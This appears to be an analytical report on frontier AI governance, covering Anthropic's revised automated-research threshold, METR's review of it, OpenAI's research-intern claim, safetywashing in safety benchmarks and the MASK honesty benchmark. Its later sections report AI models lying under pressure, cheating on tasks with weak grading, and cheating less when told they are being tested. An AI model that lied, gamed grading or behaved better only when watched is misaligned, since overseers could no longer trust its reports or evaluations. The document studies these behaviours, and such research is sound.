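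OpenAI's delay is also some evidence against the claim that a company cannot slow down alone, since OpenAI did so for a few weeks and still released its model. It is weak evidence about whether a company could pause for a year, which is closer to what Anthropic's old promise might have required.

### Definitions set by law

Companies no longer control all of these definitions. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage the gravest risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks "as defined under" the California law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* puts the framework's threshold for systemic risk at more than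 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

The harm threshold in OpenAI's legal document is far below the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in its voluntary framework. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would meet only the lower threshold. When OpenAI (2026) announced the legal document in May, it said the voluntary framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. But the legal document is stricter on the size of the harm, and OpenAI cannot change California's definition by publishing a new version.

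## When AI research counts as automated: Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's goal

Anthropic and OpenAI use their AI models to help build the next ones. If each model speeds up work on its successor, AI could improve faster than anyone can test it. Anthropic therefore has a capability threshold for automated AI research. It has reworded the threshold four times since 2024, and in November 2026 it declared that the latest version had been met. OpenAI treats a similar ability as a goal, and said in September 2026 that it had reached that goal.

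### Five versions of the threshold

Most of the table comes from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | What would cross the threshold | Anthropic's reason for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | Such AI could advance faster than Anthropic can assess the risks |
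| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as a lower and a higher level | To clarify which abilities need more than the existing safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, for example by fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a rewrite of the whole policy |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As before, but "double" refers to progress in overall AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity | Readers had pointed out that the wording was ambiguous |
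| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or a doubled rate of progress that plausibly comes from AI and seems likely to rise further | People had asked about steady progress that would have slowed without AI |

The largest change came in February 2026, when Version 3.0 dropped the lower level and kept only the comparison with large teams. A model would have crossed the lower level if it could do a junior researcher's whole job. In the changelog, Anthropic gave no separate reason for dropping the lower level and referred readers to its announcement of the rewrite.

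The July text gives two ways to cross the threshold. Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Or the rate of progress could double relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic can count either an expected or an observed doubling.

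### What it takes to double progress

Anthropic combines two sources of progress, more computing and more efficient algorithms. In the policy's example, computing grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so models improve as much as they would with nine times the computing alone. At double that rate, one year would bring two successive ninefold gains, which multiply to 81-fold.

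If computing still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, arrives at a similar figure of 2.5 to 3 times in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Researchers would have to speed up by even more, because they also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. To triple progress with the same computing, a company would need nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thinks the company might really need about ten times the labour.

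The April clarification mattered because anyone who had taken version 3.0 to mean doubled productivity had a much lower threshold in mind than Anthropic did. Under the same model, if AI doubled what researchers got done, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast. Computing would grow as before, so overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, a 14-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one. Anthropic's reading better fits the original phrase about two years of progress in one. On its website, Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, though in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

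### Three imagined companies

The versions can disagree about the same facts. Suppose three companies have each been making ninefold progress a year.

- At the first, AI can now do all the work of an entry-level researcher and doubles what the other researchers get done. Yearly progress rises to 14-fold.
- At the second, AI cannot do a junior researcher's whole job, but it helps everyone so much that yearly progress rises to 81-fold. Staff expect the pace to keep rising.
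- At the third, a chip shortage stops the growth in computing, which would have cut yearly progress to threefold. AI makes algorithms improve twice as fast, so progress stays at ninefold. It cannot do a junior researcher's whole job either.

| Version | Junior researcher replaced | Progress doubled | Progress steady because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Crossed | Crossed | Probably not crossed |
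| March 2025 | Lower level crossed | Higher level crossed | Probably not crossed |
| February 2026 | Depends on the meaning of "double" | Crossed | Probably not crossed |
| April 2026 | Not crossed | Crossed | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |

The third company's AI doubles the rate of progress compared with a world without AI, but not compared with the past. The July text explicitly excluded steady progress of this kind. The earlier versions mentioned acceleration, or two years of progress in one, so on a natural reading they excluded it too. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI keeps getting faster at building better AI. The third company's pace may stay the same if whatever is slowing progress continues to offset the help from AI.

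There is a good case for this exclusion, because at a steady pace the people who test models and build safeguards have as much time between generations as before. But the offset may not last. If the chip shortage ended and computing again grew threefold a year, the third company's progress would jump from ninefold to 27-fold. The company would also depend on AI for much of its research, which gives a model more chances to interfere with the training of its successors. Anthropic's July policy lists that danger elsewhere, but reaching the threshold is no longer a warning of it.

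### From "increasingly difficult" to "not yet"

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of the two 2025 levels. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult", and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that level.

Once a model crossed the lower level, the old policy required Anthropic to explain in writing how it was handling the risk that the model might pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised to publish such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed that level. It published the one for Opus 4.6 with the February announcement. Removing the level therefore took away a warning sign but had less effect on what Anthropic had to publish.

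Anthropic's first Risk Report, also from February, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a possibility the overall argument did not cover.

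METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report also depended substantially on non-public evidence, such as Anthropic's internal tests of research ability.

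By August, Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer showed gains in capability, and Claude wrote a large majority of the code that went into the company's products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the July change to the threshold.

In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that help from AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the unpublished figures that one leading indicator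 implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR was right about this. Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03, so the evidence could not show which side of the line Anthropic was on. The answer was "probably not" in the private version but "no" in the public one. That left out the doubt, which was the most important part of the answer because the question exists to give early warning.

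### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and drew on about 15 interviews and internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

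Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Basis of the estimate | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
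| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from assumptions about how task difficulty varies, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

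METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On that estimate, AI would account for about 72 percentage points of a 90% rise in pace. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share, and METR called its estimate substantially uncertain.

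Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 with a recent Haiku model, and that adding newer, unreleased internal models raised it to 1.9. He writes that with released models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in pace.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

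Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a description of what speeds up AI research would help every rival, including careless ones. But Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to keep that description secret, so the public cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous and how much was merely useful to competitors. METR's report is still much stronger evidence than a statement by Anthropic alone, because METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where redactions mattered.

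Also on 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible, because a warning threshold is useful only if models reach it before they become dangerous.

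METR's benchmark estimate does not establish whether Anthropic met the threshold in the July text, because that text uses the fastest sustained progress without AI as one of its baselines. If a company's scores had risen by 10 points a year on average but by 12 in its best stretch, a new pace of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the best. According to Brinsa, a relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may have made the later increase look larger than it was. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, while the threshold covers AI capabilities in general. Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's report and the policy that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold.

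### The filing of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to go public, and on 2 November it told investors in documents for the American financial regulator that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. The company added that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

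On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company had based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

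The distinction affects what Anthropic has to do. Risk Reports need outside review only for "highly capable" models, those that Anthropic has concluded cross the threshold. On a literal reading, the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, so the requirement does not yet apply. Another promise can apply before a model crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors and will "imminently develop" a highly capable model, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The first filing also used the word "imminently", so Anthropic should explain whether it thinks it has such a lead.

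### Did the threshold move because the models were close?

Critics charge that Anthropic changes its thresholds as its models approach them, and the dates support this. It dropped the junior researcher level two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule that level out. It excluded steady progress on 8 July, a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. The Next Web points to a similar change in May, when the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons went from AI that could "significantly help" people who might build them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August Anthropic reported that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, this would have come close to admitting that they had crossed it.

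The first point in Anthropic's defence is that it publishes old versions of the policy, copies with most of the changes marked, and a changelog. Anthropic's own explanation of the July text is the best evidence that the text excludes steady progress. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the Risk Reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August one contained alarming information the company had not been obliged to disclose. A public record does not make a change right, but it suggests that Anthropic was not trying to hide it.

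The concept is also very hard to define, as the different measures of Anthropic's speed-up show. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR found that the models were improving about twice as fast. These numbers are compatible, because faster coding helps little when an experiment has to wait for a long training run.

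Even "productivity" needs a careful definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests counting staff as four times as productive with AI if the company would be equally happy to swap the AI for employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. By that standard, the post considers a fourfold gain at Anthropic very unlikely. The definition is clear, but the gain can't be measured directly because nobody can make the swap.

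Anthropic's old threshold, replacing a junior researcher, was easier to picture than the new one, doubling the rate of progress, but it was not necessarily a better warning. A company could replace its junior staff without speeding up progress much, or double its progress while still needing them. People fear that progress will outrun safety work, and the later versions of the policy describe this more directly. Anthropic could have had both advantages by keeping the old threshold as an early warning and adding the new one above it. It suggests in its policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible, but as of July it had not added any.

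The strongest evidence against the charge is that Anthropic declared the revised threshold met. METR's public estimate of 1.9 would have allowed it to keep arguing that the figure was slightly below two. Instead, it used the clause about expected progress to reach the less convenient answer. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the July text as its newest version, so it had not moved the threshold again after crossing it.

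However, the declaration counts for less than it would have in 2025. Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause, so it had much less to lose by making the declaration. METR had just published its own doubts, and Anthropic had seen the evidence behind them. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose a risk it knows about. The record is mixed. The April change was a real clarification and the July one had a reasonable argument behind it, but removing the junior researcher from the threshold in February took away a useful warning just as it was becoming hard to avoid.

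### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of graphics chips, but did not specify what tasks it should complete or how often it should succeed. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the intern goal on time.

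OpenAI published more informative numbers on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that when its agents, AI models that work through a task on their own, were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied greatly by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models.

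Whether this amounts to an intern depends on what one expects of interns. Few people would expect an intern to finish every task without help, and an assistant that watches training runs overnight can be valuable even if it cannot write the serving code. But an agent that fails at more than half of its half-day tasks could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, which was Anthropic's standard in 2024. An intern and an entry-level researcher sound like similar standards, but the same system can meet one and fail the other if one company requires only that AI be useful in the role and the other requires it to do the whole job.

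The rate covers only tasks that people gave to the agents, so it also depends on which tasks they chose. Suppose that in March half of the tasks were easy and half were hard, and the agents completed 40% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones. The overall rate would be 23%. If researchers then kept the hard tasks for themselves, the rate would rise to 40% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may instead give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Testing the agents on the same set of tasks in both months would separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks.

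OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, although OpenAI's own costs may well be lower. The figure shows how heavily the researchers rely on AI, but not how much faster the research moves. Anthropic's July text at least limits the cost of a model that replaces its staff, while OpenAI's goal, as Altman announced it, included no such limit.

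### Opposite incentives

Companies have reason to announce early that they have reached a goal, and to delay announcing that they have crossed a warning threshold. If OpenAI's intern is useful for some tasks and hopeless at others, OpenAI gains by stressing the successes, because reaching a goal attracts customers, staff and investors. If Anthropic's models are close to a threshold that brings new duties, Anthropic gains by stressing what they still cannot do. Two companies with identical models could describe them very differently without either saying anything false.

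The record partly fits this. OpenAI declared its goal met without having announced a measurable test for it, and Anthropic told the public "not yet" when its private estimate was close to two. But OpenAI also published the 25% figure, which does not support its claim to have built an intern. And once Anthropic had investors to persuade, crossing a warning threshold was partly good news, because it suggested the company was improving its product faster than before.

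*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) relates METR's findings to the regulatory question of what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. If a law attached duties to that phrase, companies would have a new reason to define it narrowly. Using the same measure for the goal and the warning would help. If the success rate at which OpenAI could count its intern as built also triggered stronger safeguards, the company could not announce the intern while putting off the safeguards.

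## Safety benchmarks that mostly measure general capability

The same improvement in a model can count as a goal reached, a danger sign or progress in safety. Researchers usually report progress in safety as a higher score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. But larger models with more training do better on most tests, including many meant to measure truthfulness or ethics. A company can therefore present a gain in general capability as a gain in safety, a practice called *safetywashing*.

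*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely correlated with general capability, which lets researchers present capability gains as safety progress. They can do this without intending to mislead. The paper notes that a safety team's work tends to be labelled "safety" by default, and that researchers applying for safety grants also have a reason to use the label.

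### How to calculate the correlation

The team, led by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, compared 26 chat models in three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks, such as school maths and medical exam questions, and put them all on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most between models. Benchmarks that rise and fall with the others get more weight. This sum, the capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the twelve sets of results.
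3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. It is 100% if the order is the same, −100% if one order is the reverse of the other, and near zero if the two are unrelated.

The table shows an invented example with five models and two capability benchmarks. With only two benchmarks, the method gives each the same weight, 0.71. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its rules.

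| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | −1.87 | 35% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 60% | −0.58 | 30% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 50% | −0.50 | 45% | 70% |
| D | 60% | 70% | 0.79 | 50% | 30% |
| E | 90% | 80% | 2.15 | 65% | 50% |

Model A's maths result is 1.22 standard deviations below average and its knowledge result 1.41 below, so its capability score is 0.71 × (−1.22 − 1.41), or −1.87. For five models, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6*S*/120, where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The truthfulness ranking differs from the capability ranking only in the order of A and B, so *S* is 2 and the correlation is 90%. For jailbreaks *S* is 26 and the correlation is −30%. A developer could expect to raise the truthfulness score, but not the jailbreak score, just by making a more capable model.

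### What Ren and colleagues found

These are some of the real results for chat models. The team scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
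| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks that people have posted online | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

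For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. TruthfulQA and ETHICS therefore correlated with general capability at least as strongly as capability benchmarks typically correlated with each other. The jangle fallacy, a term from psychology, is the assumption that two tests measure different things because they have different names.

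Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low, but with only 26 models, the lower figures are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for CrowS-Pairs runs from about −14% to 62%. The figures near 80% are much more precise.

"Safetywashing" gives BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, as an example of misuse. In BBQ's ambiguous questions, the text does not reveal which of two people did something, and a biased model guesses from a stereotype. In the other questions, the text contains the answer, so they mainly test reading comprehension. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a −37.3% correlation with general capability, compared with 76.8% for the others. The BBQ paper presented the second set only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety metric.

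The paper also criticised work led by Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the paper. He had led the creation of ETHICS, a benchmark that the paper found a developer could easily use for safetywashing.

### Two ways to measure calibration

The choice of formula can also determine whether a safety metric tracks capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. One measure of this is calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Another is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better on both measures.

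For a model that always states the same confidence, the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24, or 0.24. A model that is always 99% sure and right 90% of the time is overconfident by nine points, but its Brier score is 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10, which is lower and therefore much better. On a broad knowledge test, chat models' accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with their Brier scores but only a 20.1% correlation with their calibration error.

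Ren and colleagues recommend calibration error both for comparing models and for comparing techniques on a single model, although they think the Brier score may isolate calibration in the second case. They also argue that a rule limiting a metric to single-model comparisons tends to break down once the metric becomes popular. However, a model could get a perfect calibration error by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which would not help a user decide which answers to trust.

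### Objections to the method

The team discussed the paper with readers in the comments on its post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. One commenter objected that the correlations reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks themselves. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually had more safety training, which could have raised their safety scores. If developers started removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive even if its questions stayed the same. Somebody could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to test.

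One author agreed that the correlations do not establish causation and depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. The author defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thought they made most sense for models built with the same techniques.

The paper's results for base models help to answer the objection. These models have learned to predict text but have not had the later training that turns them into assistants, which is when developers do much of their safety training. TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was still 69.7% among base models, so safety training is unlikely to explain most of it.

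A second commenter pointed out that a high correlation is harmless if the scores barely differ. If five models score between 70.1% and 70.5% in exact order of capability, the correlation is 100%, but nobody could advertise a 0.4-point gain as a breakthrough. An author agreed that the paper should have said more about this.

A gain in capability can also be a gain in safety. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents, but they argue that safety researchers should work on the problems that scale will not solve and leave the rest to the people already making models more capable. They also point out that greater capability makes a model more useful to someone building a weapon, so the total risk can rise while many safety scores improve.

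This is good advice about where to spend a limited research budget, but the paper goes further and defines AI safety research as goals that are "empirically separable" from general capability. Under that definition, whether a problem counts as safety research depends on how today's models score. The definition also conflicts with one of the team's aims, finding training methods that make safety improve along with capability. If a method did this for jailbreaks, resistance to them would rise with capability, and the method's success would make the jailbreak benchmark look like a tool for safetywashing.

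A low correlation with general capability does not show that a benchmark measures safety, as the paper acknowledges. A test of something irrelevant, such as the number of letters in a model's name, would probably have a low correlation too. A strongly negative correlation can mean that the benchmark rewards a lack of capability. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge and gives points for wrong answers, so a model can score well by knowing very little. A company could not use WMDP to present a bigger model as a safer one, but a high score might come from a careful safeguard or from a weak model.

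### From correct answers to honest ones

TruthfulQA has 817 questions about things many people get wrong. When it was new, larger models tended to do worse on it because they repeated more of the misconceptions in their training text. The trend reversed with even larger models. Developers also used accuracy to measure honesty. In 2023, Anthropic said its honesty evaluations tested whether models were "providing accurate and factual information".

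Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate the two. A model is accurate if what it believes matches the facts, and honest if what it states matches what it believes. People disagree about whether AI models have beliefs at all, so the benchmark uses a practical rule. A model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when it is under no pressure to give a false one. The test works like this:

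1. The researchers choose a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)
2. They give the model a task that a false statement would help it complete. It might have to write a press release for a politician who wants to boast that poverty has almost disappeared.
3. They ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If the answer is yes or no, they also ask two indirect questions. If the replies are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief, and do not count its statement as a lie.
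4. Another AI model works out what each reply asserts about the proposition, and a program compares the results.

| The model's belief about the poverty rate | Its press release | Accurate belief? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Yes | No |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | No | Yes |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

The first and last rows would pass a test that checked only whether the press release was true, while the first and third would pass a test of honesty.

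The change in definition had a large effect. In the 2024 study, TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 83.1% with the amount of computing used to train a model. On MASK, the correlation with computing was 87.3% for accuracy but −59.9% for honesty. Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B had almost the same accuracy (72.5% and 72.1%), but Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Llama in 28%. These are old models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current ones lie, but they are good evidence that MASK measures something other than knowledge.

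The negative correlation is less secure than it looks, because the honesty score counts every case in which the model did not lie. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored better than GPT-4o because it lied in 13.1% of cases and GPT-4o in 44.5%. But Llama was explicitly honest in only 13.9%, compared with 21.8% for GPT-4o. In the other 73% it avoided the question or had no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out cases without a belief, the correlation weakened. It disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied even once in ten attempts. The claim that larger models were no more honest than smaller ones is therefore better supported by MASK than the claim that they were less honest.

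The researchers checked the automated scoring against their own labels on 150 examples, and the two agreed in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, and its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of cases. The second check is weaker because it relies on the tested model's own answers.

MASK covers only part of what people mean by honesty. It doesn't measure misleading omissions, and a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The paper solves the problem of refusals by reporting the shares of honest answers, lies and evasions side by side. Some tasks also ask the model to write disinformation, and a model that complies may be following harmful instructions more than trying to deceive the person who gave them.

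Even so, the move from TruthfulQA to MASK was conceptual progress. A person who repeats a false rumour in good faith is mistaken but not dishonest, and only the new definition reflects this. The new definition also made leading models look worse, and a company could not improve its score simply by training a bigger model. The researchers gained a new benchmark to promote, but they published 1,000 of its 1,500 examples, so others can judge it. *Safetywashing* had listed the distinction between truthfulness and honesty among "dubious intuitive arguments" for research on truthful AI. Hendrycks and several other members of the *Safetywashing* team then worked on MASK, which showed that the distinction was useful once it could be tested.

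### A review of 445 benchmarks

Benchmarks can have problems other than correlation with capability. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, looking for signs of construct validity.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
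| Gave evidence that they measured it | 53.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models | 16.0% |

The reviewers found that 47.8% of the definitions were contested. These were especially common among alignment benchmarks, which test for qualities such as "harmlessness". The lack of statistics matters because small differences in scores can be due to chance. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets 84 right may be no better than one that gets 80.

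More than a quarter of the benchmarks include questions that were chosen because they were easy to obtain. This can subtly distort the results. For example, questions from an exam taken without calculators use convenient numbers, so a model's score on them may not predict how well the model handles awkward ones.

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, in more detail. They consider it a generally valid test of school maths, but less clearly a test of "logical reasoning", which some people take it to measure. Models also do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they have seen the originals in training. The capability score in *Safetywashing* uses GSM8K as one of its twelve benchmarks, so it has some of the same faults as the safety benchmarks it is used to assess.

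The review's percentages are approximate. Two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately, and the review left out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. Its eight recommendations include testing separately for skills that a benchmark requires but is not meant to measure. For instance, if a reasoning benchmark requires answers in a strict format, its developers should test whether models can produce that format.

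*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) aims to make such checks more exact by treating validity as a quantity to estimate. Coston's test for risk scores uses the same basic idea as the capability correlation. It checks whether an algorithm predicts its target better than it predicts something it should not be measuring.

### When models recognise a test

A well-designed benchmark can still mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report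 on the findings.

That figure does not show how often the suspicion of being tested changed what the model did. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and an AI judge then rated each transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the judge connected awareness of the test to a specific choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The model might behave better because it suspects that somebody is watching, or take more risks because it assumes that nothing is real.

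A simple way to check whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested is to run the same test with and without a warning. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this comparison for a task that gives a model an easy chance to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work was done in a couple of days, and its author describes it as very tentative.

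If the same rates applied more widely, a model that recognised 10% of its tests would cheat in about 31% of them, and one that recognised 90% would cheat in about 10%. Both would cheat 34% of the time when they did not suspect a test. More capable models have tended to recognise tests more often, so safety benchmark scores that were once independent of capability could start to rise with it, even if models behaved no better in ordinary use.

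Something like this may already have happened. On a benchmark of such tasks that peralice was helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice's impression was that the two models lied and exploited weak grading about equally often.

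## Interpretability research changes its goal

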